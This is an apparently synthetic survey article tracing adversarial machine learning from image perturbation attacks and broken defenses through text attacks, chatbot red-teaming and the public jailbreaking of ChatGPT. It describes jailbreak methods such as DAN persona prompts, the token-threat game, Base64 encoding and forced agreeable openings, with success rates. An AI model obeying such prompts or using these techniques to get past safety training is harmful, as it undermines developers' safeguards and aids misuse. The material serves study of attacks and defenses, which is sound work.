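# How jailbreaking became the center of adversarial machine learning after 2022

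## What adversarial machine learning studied before chatbots

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make learned systems fail, and how to prevent it. A learned system, or model, is a program that gets its behavior by fitting its weights, a large set of internal numbers, to data, instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Early work dealt with spammers who misspelled words to get past statistical email filters. Researchers have also studied attacks that corrupt a model's training data (poisoning) and attacks that work out whether a given record was in that data (membership inference). For roughly a decade, though, the field mainly studied images altered slightly to fool a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the attention moved to jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that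 a user writes to get a language model to do what its developer's safeguards should prevent.

### The bounded-perturbation problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and, with changes a person could hardly see, caused an error on every image they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labeled all the altered versions "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. When it made handwritten digits barely readable to people, the classifier was still right about half the time, while tailored changes about sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to zero.

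Over the next few years the field settled on a standard form of the problem, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, wrote out roughly as follows:

choose δ to maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, written as a list of numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The correct label, say "cat", is y. The loss L measures how wrong the model is. It is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on "cat" and large when it puts little there. The attacker adds δ, another list of 3,072 numbers, to x. The size of this change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size in several ways, including the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance between the two images, and the largest change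 to any single value. Computers usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 on the last measure lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

Anyone who has the model can easily find a good δ. Training computes the gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss for each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for each pixel value instead, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier labeled correctly with 88% confidence before the change and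 labeled guacamole with 99% confidence after it. Carlini admits that nobody has a motive to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. Researchers were interested in how small a change could push a good model into an arbitrary error, and in how cleanly they could measure a defense by running the attack on a set of test images and counting how many the model still classified correctly.

### Threat models, transfer and the two main defenses

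A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the bounded problem, the attacker wants the model to give either any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and can change the image by up to ε. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

An attack built on one model often works on another, a property called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw this between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate sets of images. Digits altered to defeat a simple linear classifier caused error rates of about 48% in two deeper networks, whereas digits altered by a smaller amount to defeat one of those deeper networks caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the other. Despite this variation, a black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the target system, can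 train a substitute, attack that with full knowledge, and send the results to the real target.

The defense that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as one problem nested in another:

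choose θ to minimize the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem described above. The outer part is ordinary training of the weights θ, except that the model learns from the worst images the attacker can find. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the resulting network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks its makers tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, it kept 46%, when the best ordinary networks reached about 95% on unaltered pictures. This was a large improvement over earlier work, but still far from a secure system. Mądry and colleagues described this limited kind of robustness as a "stepping stone".

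A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change of size ε or less can alter the model's answer, however clever the attack. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as rotating the image or replacing it.

### Defenses published and broken

Most proposed defenses came without a proof that they worked. Their inventors tested them against existing attacks and reported good results. Someone then built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defense.

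Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting altered images, drawn from seven papers. One method added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it to put attacks there. It caught 98.5% of attempts by an attacker who did not know about the extra category. When Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the classifier with the category included, they succeeded every time, and the changes they needed were only about 10% larger on average. Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on combinations of weak defenses, including some whose parts seemed to suit each other.

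Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue, and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to attackers. Some, for instance, passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient, which left an attacker no slope to follow. The model's errors remained, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. To get around such cleaning steps, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the model as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute the claims of Mądry and colleagues. The study left out two defenses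 that came with proofs. It won the best-paper award at another leading conference, according to Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page of advice that he and others later expanded into a full paper on how to test a defense.

Researchers partly followed the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defenses whose inventors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defenses from the top conferences and broke all of them, in most cases down to the level of a model with no defense. They chose the thirteen to show a variety of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all published defenses. It is still damning for peer review, because reviewers had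 accepted all thirteen and nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own inventors. Those tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without refitting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

Defenses improved little afterwards. In his talk, Carlini shows that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 climbed until 2020 and then stayed roughly flat for four years. He also describes attacking a defense newly published at a top security conference. Following the gradient made the model *more* accurate, so he reversed the direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. By his count, researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the problem by then.

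### Whether anyone would attack this way

Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection, which would apply even if a defense worked. They found well over fifty papers that used the standard rules, most of them citing security as the motivation, but could not find a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change nobody could notice. A common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Spammers who send images make them from scratch, so there is no original that the images need to resemble.

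They also tried the larger changes themselves on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules. Altering only the background reduced its accuracy to zero, though every digit remained legible. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled the classifier, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. Many defenses made models less accurate on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who kept submitting ordinary pictures until one failed might succeed more easily against a defended model than an undefended one.

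The usual reply is that the bounded problem was a first test that any secure model would have to pass. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes a necessary but not sufficient condition, which also let researchers compare methods on equal terms. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the defenses, are coauthors of the paper. The logic is sound, because an attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against that attacker. But most of what Gilmer and colleagues said about security still holds, because passing the test would not have protected anybody against the bag over the stop sign.

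Ian Goodfellow had helped to set up the bounded problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder cases. He later co-authored the 2018 critique and agreed that the best solutions had not carried over, though a footnote records his view that such work was still useful basic research. Eight years later, Rando and colleagues describe even the toy problem as largely unsolved.

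### Chat models and refusals

A chat model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text that includes much of the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds the developer would rather not supply. The developer then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant, using a smaller, curated set of examples and people's ratings of its answers. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse some requests. In Carlini's example, somebody asks OpenAI's GPT-4 how to end all humans, and it answers that it cannot possibly help with that. Safety training makes such refusals likely, but it does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining, and the same question in other words may still get an answer. An attacker may write anything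 at any length, and no formula defines which answers count as harmful, so neither ε nor y has an obvious counterpart for chat models.

### What "the center of the field" could mean

Whether jailbreaking became the center of adversarial machine learning depends partly on the measure. Papers are the easiest to count, and the nine thousand on altered images, written over about ten years, give some idea of what a newer topic has to match. But a paper count gives a routine variation on a known attack the same weight as a study that changes how everybody tests. A second measure is what the most influential researchers chose to work on next, since a few people did a great deal to set the standards for image defenses (Carlini co-wrote all three of the studies that broke them in bulk). A third is money, in the form of grants, salaries and rewards for finding flaws, which can grow well before the published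 research does or go to different topics. The last is official attention, meaning what governments test for, write into rules and act on.

Research on language models also needs to be counted separately from research on jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues say that the field's focus has shifted to language models and other generative models, and they illustrate the shift with six research areas, only one of which is jailbreaks. The others include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an application feeds to a model, as well as poisoning and membership inference, which researchers were studying long before chatbots.

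## Attacks on language models before ChatGPT

Researchers had been attacking language models for at least five years when ChatGPT came out. They worked in two groups that had little to do with each other. One group took gradient attacks that had been used on images and adapted them to text. The other, mostly at companies building chatbots, had people or other models talk to a chatbot until it produced something offensive.

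### Why text is harder to attack than images

An attacker can change an image's pixel values by amounts too small to see, but text is made of discrete words. Following the gradient a short distance from one word leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Readers can also see any change to a text, and even a small one can alter the correct answer. For example, a classifier should switch from positive to negative when an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review.

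Text attacks therefore needed a substitute for the limit ε. According to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), they generally aimed either to keep the text looking almost the same, for example by adding a typo, or to preserve its meaning, for example by substituting a synonym.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient despite all this. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss for those numbers, just as for pixel values. The attacker cannot move the word slightly, but can use the gradient to predict what a complete swap would do. Close to the current word, the loss behaves roughly like a straight slope, so the change in loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

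estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient of the loss

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate for single characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses the equivalent form shown here, with embeddings.

Suppose a toy sentiment classifier represents each word with an embedding of two numbers and correctly labels a review as positive. The attacker wants to replace a word whose embedding is (1, 0), where the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The two candidate replacements are word A at (0, 1) and word B at (2, 0).

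- Swapping in A changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimate is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.7.
- Swapping in B changes it by (1, 0), so the estimate is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.2) = +0.5.

The attacker picks the word swap that is estimated to raise the loss the most. Trying every possible swap in a 20-word review, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would mean running the classifier a million times. Estimating the effects of all the swaps takes one forward and one backward pass, plus some arithmetic that needs little compute.

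The estimate of how a word swap changes the loss can be wrong because the gradient gives the slope only at the old word. The new word may be far from the old one, and the loss may curve downward between them. Image attacks avoid this problem by taking small steps, but text attacks can't because there are no words in between to stop at. Two swaps that each look good can also cancel each other out. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore made one swap at a time, recomputed the gradient after each, and pursued several promising sequences of swaps at once. Wallace and colleagues also ran the model on the best few candidates to see which worked. Attacks on chatbots reused the estimate in 2023.

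*HotFlip* attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. Changing the last letter of "mood" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday made the classifier label it science and technology instead of world news, with 95% confidence. When the attacker could change up to a tenth of the characters, the classifier mislabeled more than 90% of articles with at least 90% confidence. The changes hardly affected people who sorted the altered articles, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. After adversarial training, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 98%.

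Replacing whole words worked much less well. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common words like "the". Under those rules, they fooled a film-review classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labeled correctly.

### Distracting sentences and synonyms

Other researchers worked without gradients. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence at the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about the city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence gave the city someone called Tadakatsu moved to in 1881. Software wrote the sentences from rules, and paid workers corrected the grammar.

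Adding an irrelevant sentence to each paragraph lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%, measured by how far the model's answer overlapped with the correct one. When Jia and Liang let a search program add any string of English words, even a meaningless one, the average for four of the models fell to 7%. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random, so the task had not become much harder for them. The models failed to notice that a different name and year made the added sentence irrelevant, which is almost the reverse of the weakness in image classifiers, which react to changes that do not matter.

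Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, went back to changing words. Their attack, TextFooler, requires a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences where the image attacks set a maximum size of change:

find x′ such that the model's answer changes, subject to similarity(x, x′) ≥ ε

TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the model's confidence in each answer. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones the model relies on most. It then tries synonyms for those words in order of importance, discarding any that are the wrong part of speech or that, according to a separate model, change the sentence's meaning too much. The main target was BERT, a leading language model of the time, which Jin and colleagues had trained as a classifier. Its accuracy on long film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with about 6% of the words changed and an average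 of 1,134 queries per review. The accuracy of a version that detected fake news fell from 97.8% to 19.3%.

Those figures depend on the new sentences meaning the same as the old ones. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that TextFooler and another synonym attack often broke the rules on meaning and grammar that they were supposed to follow. Somebody had to judge whether a text attack counted. Image researchers had mostly avoided arguments about this because anybody can check whether a change to an image is smaller than ε.

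### From wrong labels to offensive text

All these attacks tried to move the model away from a correct answer, but when a model writes text, the attacker has to choose a bad output to aim for. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018) describes an early attempt to find inputs that would make small dialogue models produce replies such as "i hate you".

In a single paper, Wallace and colleagues went from changing a classifier's labels to making a language model generate offensive text. They looked for universal triggers, short sequences of tokens that cause the same failure when placed in front of any input. The search starts with a neutral word repeated several times, then swaps tokens using the *HotFlip* estimate, averaged over a batch of inputs. The loss now measures how far the model is from the output the attacker wants, so the attacker picks the swap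 with the largest estimated *fall* in the loss.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked classifiers. Adding three odd words to the start of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. They also attacked three models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence did imply the second, adding a single common word to the start of the second reduced the models' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less, even though the search for that word had used only two of the models. The researchers traced the failure to the training data, in which the people who wrote contradictory sentences had used the word so often that its presence alone was almost enough to identify a contradiction.

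Wallace and colleagues next attacked reading comprehension models. The attacker chose an answer in advance, and the trigger made the model give it for nearly half of all "who", "when" and "where" questions. They imagined somebody planting a trigger on a web page so that a search engine or home assistant would read out something vulgar. This idea is close to the prompt injections that appeared in September 2022.

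Their last target was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. They wrote thirty short racist statements and searched for a prefix that made the model more likely to produce them. No prefix could force one exact sentence after every input, so they aimed for similar text. The search returned six tokens of nonsense. Of 100 samples generated after this trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2 in 100 when the input was only the trigger's one token naming a racial group. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times larger, where the rate was 58%. The attack resembles a later attack on a chatbot in nearly every technical respect, except that GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

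The same kind of search was also useful for measuring what language models had learned. Researchers were already testing this by having models fill in blanks, but the results depended heavily on the wording. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised the share of facts they could retrieve from 31.1% to 39.6% just by finding better phrasings. *AutoPrompt* (2020) automated the process by searching for trigger tokens. It drew out what BERT and a larger relative, RoBERTa, had learned about four tasks, including sentiment analysis and factual recall, and got more accurate answers than hand-written prompts did. The search methods used to make models fail can evidently also draw out better answers, which makes it harder to prevent a model from revealing what it has learned.

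### Red-teaming chatbots

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist messages. Chatbot developers wanted to find such failures before the public did, and they called this work "red-teaming", a term borrowed from the US military. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the military used the term in the 1960s for simulations that anticipated Soviet threats.

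Early attacks often targeted the filters around a chatbot. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) describes a loop in which people try to get offensive messages past a classifier, and developers then retrain it on the messages that succeed. Those messages contained less swearing than existing datasets and more figures of speech, negation and allusions that require world knowledge. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Jing Xu and colleagues tested the chatbots themselves on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot. One of their safer models responded to provocation by asking whether the user wanted to change the subject, although it still failed in some cases.

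*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is a set of 100,000 sentence openings for measuring how often a model continues ordinary web text with something toxic when no one is attacking it. Developers of large models adopted it as a standard test. *GLaM* (2021) tested its model with it, using an automatic scorer to estimate how likely each ending was to offend. Even harmless openings were very likely to get at least one toxic ending if the model had enough tries.

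### Models attacking models

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) replaced human testers, who are slow and expensive, with a three-step procedure. One language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. The chatbot was a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Its only instructions on how to behave were in a hand-written introduction placed before each conversation.

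Perez and colleagues asked the questioning model for half a million questions to start a conversation, without telling it to be provocative. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, about 3.7%. They then trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing out offensive answers and penalizing it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With a weak penalty, over 40% of the answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human attackers.

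The method also found 1,709 cases in which the chatbot repeated at least thirteen consecutive words from its training data. The chatbot sometimes gave out real people's phone numbers as its own, and one offensive joke it told appeared 546 times in the training data. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made the next more likely. The counts all depend on the classifier, which can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones. Perez and colleagues recommended the method for finding failures, not for proving that none remained. They also warned that outsiders, who would need only one success, could attack commercial models in the same automated way.

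### How size and training changed the difficulty

In August 2022, the language model developer Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), the largest study of this kind up to then. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 people, mostly through an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attacker talked with an assistant, tried to make it behave badly, and rated the result from 0 to 4. After every message, the attacker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

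The attackers did not know which model they were attacking. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size had four versions.

| Version | How it worked | Difficulty of attack, by harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A pretrained model with one sample conversation to imitate | Little change with size |
| Prompted | The same model with fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as plain |
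| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote sixteen replies, and the attacker saw only the two with the best scores | Hard at every size |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Further training rewarded the prompted model for replies with better scores | Harder as size grew, and level with rejection sampling at 52 billion |

The last row shows the main finding, which was encouraging because it suggested that safety training would work better as models grew. But that finding is based on a score the model had been trained to maximize. Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any version in the attackers' own ratings. Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack on both measures, though its replies were often harmless only because they were evasive. The prompted version gave almost no protection once a person was trying to get around it, although the same technique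 had done well in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

What counted as a success was also uncertain. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, their ratings and the attacker's agreed only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, or 0.49 when they only had to separate success from failure). Some attackers had asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and neither they nor the researchers could necessarily tell whether the instructions would have worked.

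### Why neither line was central

Researchers who used gradients to build attacks had few real systems to target. Wallace and colleagues cited fake-news detectors and home assistants as reasons to worry, but ran their experiments on research models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) says in its ethics statement that its attacks were not aimed at real-world systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words, which made many published attacks impractical. One exception, cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues, was a 2017 attack that misled Google's public service for scoring toxic comments simply by adding spaces or dots between letters. Image research still had an older literature and cleaner measurements, so a student who wanted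 to work on attacks had little reason to start with text.

Most of the generators did not refuse anything. They sometimes produced toxic text after an ordinary sentence, so eliciting it did not require an ingenious attack. Perez and colleagues recommended giving Gopher more examples of a speaker declining to answer, which means refusal was then a proposed fix. Without refusals, an attack could show that a model was sometimes offensive, which its developers already knew, but not that it was doing something they had specifically trained it not to do. Companies had begun to deploy models trained with human feedback by 2022, but the ones that Ganguli and colleagues studied were not open to the public.

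The two groups also wanted different things from an attack. Perez and colleagues looked for questions that a user might type, and set aside strings generated with gradients as arbitrary or unintelligible. Ganguli and colleagues likewise called such strings a different kind of attack from their own. Setting them aside was reasonable for a team trying to anticipate ordinary users, but it meant that hardly anybody was running the strongest available search against the models with the best safety training. Perez and colleagues did suggest that developers, who had the weights, try such a search.

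Finally, few people outside the field were interested. Anthropic paid most of its attackers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Companies had good reasons not to publish embarrassing results, as Ganguli and colleagues complained. Their own dataset also lacked a type of attack they had found in informal experiments, in which the user asked the assistant to play a malevolent character. The model trained with human feedback had looked promising in the main experiment, but it produced offensive text in response to this attack.

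## Persona prompts and the public jailbreaking of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The company had trained it to refuse inappropriate requests but said in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". A separate filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, but OpenAI expected it to make mistakes too. About a million people signed up in the first week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from that December.

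### Release day

Users got past ChatGPT's refusals within hours. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples from Twitter of people asking for forbidden material as a poem, an acting exercise or a demonstration of how an AI should not answer. Learn Prompting, an online guide, lists two of that day's posts, by the users @NickEMoran and @m1guelpf. A user posting as Derek Parfait had the model suggest ways around its own restrictions. Some attempts failed, including a request for information to make a novel accurate, and Mowshowitz already saw signs that OpenAI was adding safeguards. He expected them to be futile because somebody would always find a way to use any capability the model still had.

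Scott Alexander compared the public jailbreaking of ChatGPT on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence. The training made the model less likely to write violent content, but clever prompts could still produce it.

### DAN and its successors

The best-known jailbreak came about two weeks later. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) dates it to December 15. A 22-year-old student who gave reporters only his first name, Walker, invented it and posted it on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It was a persona prompt, which asks the model to play a character exempt from its rules, in this case DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he had spent about an hour and a half testing the wording. Other users were making deliberately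 evil versions of ChatGPT, and he wanted a neutral one that ignored the restrictions.

In the role of DAN, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for killing President Kennedy and predicted to the minute when AI would escape human control, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). ChatGPT also explained how to remove a person's teeth as painfully as possible. Little of this was dangerous knowledge, but a paragraph of ordinary English had undone OpenAI's training of the model not to give controversial opinions or help with crimes.

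Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They changed the wording until it did and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. David Blunk wrote DAN 3.0, which Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates to January 9, 2023. On February 4 a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost four each time it refused, and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. Users could not carry out the threat, but many reported that it worked, and the post went viral. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that the model only looks for likely next words. A frightened, obedient reply plausibly follows a death threat.

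Two more versions appeared on February 7. By then OpenAI seemed to have added filters, according to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*. When Vice's reporters tried the persona, ChatGPT accepted the role but refused to say the worst word it knew. The inventors' motives varied. SessionGloomy wanted to see whether it could be done and how popular the post would be compared with other people's DANs. The author of DAN 6.0 objected to what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT. Several thought OpenAI had made the model too restrictive, though they generally agreed it needed some restrictions.

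Users took refusals as signs that OpenAI had patched a prompt, but this is weak evidence because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN to either the Post or Vice. It had told the Post in December that it was updating the model weekly. Willison (2023), a programmer's blog, quotes an MIT Technology Review report on one of OpenAI's methods, in which one chatbot wrote attacks on another and OpenAI added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. This is adversarial training, the main defense for image classifiers, but without a limit ε to define which attacks the training has to cover.

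Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors submitted jailbreaks (a term borrowed from unlocking iPhones) and voted on how well they worked. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that getting an answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. An OpenAI spokesperson encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but the company also warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason for releasing the models. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher, criticized how this worked in practice. She told Fortune (2023) that a flaw would go viral on Twitter and might then get fixed if it was bad enough or if somebody influential had pointed it out.

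### How long the prompts lasted and how well they worked

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), presented at a leading security conference in 2024, was the first systematic study of these prompts. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. Another 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, including one that posted 36 over 250 days.

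To find families of prompts, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to pick out 131 tightly linked groups, which they call "communities". About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts and circulated for an average of 42 days, while the eleven larger ones lasted an average of 208 days. The group containing the original DAN ran from January 8 to October 11, 2023. Since Walker had posted his prompt in December 2022, the collection missed the start, and other groups may also have lasted longer than the data show. Some Discord users asked each other not to share prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

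Shen and colleagues also tested whether the prompts worked, since a prompt can stay in circulation after it has stopped working. They took 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, and combined every question with five prompts from each of the eleven large groups. They ran each combination five times, which gave 107,250 samples for each of six models. They counted an attack as successful if the reply answered the question rather than refusing or only describing the subject. They then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

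| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the policy also prohibited things like political lobbying and financial advice, which the model usually provided anyway. Questions about illegal activity are a better test. The March version answered 5% of them when asked plainly, 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, and five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

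The average success rate barely changed between March and June, although users had been complaining of constant patches. The tests used versions for software developers, and the ChatGPT website may have had extra protection. In November the average success rate fell so far that the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt than without one. With many of the failed prompts, the model would not even answer what 1 + 1 is, so Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts themselves. Putting random typos in just 10% of the words raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

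### Two explanations for why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts work: *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalization*.

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a request that makes the first two aims conflict with the third, for instance by telling the model to start its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. In its training text, people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely go on to refuse, so the most likely continuation is an answer. The DAN prompts also worked this way, because they gave detailed instructions for playing the character and made the model begin its replies with the character's name.

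Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on, it was roughly:

choose the weights to maximize: human approval − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to the pretraining text)

Human approval is a score from a model trained on people's ratings, which include a preference for safe answers. The other two terms keep the language model close to what it was before this training, and β and γ set their weights. So even safety training sacrifices some safety to keep the model good at predicting text. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would still have this trade-off.

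The second cause is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written in it. The model could therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, usually failed to understand such requests, which protected it. If this is right, each new skill a model learns in pretraining is also a possible way around its safety training.

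To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods, including some controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. They read every reply and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers.

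| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Same, but with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best persona prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% |

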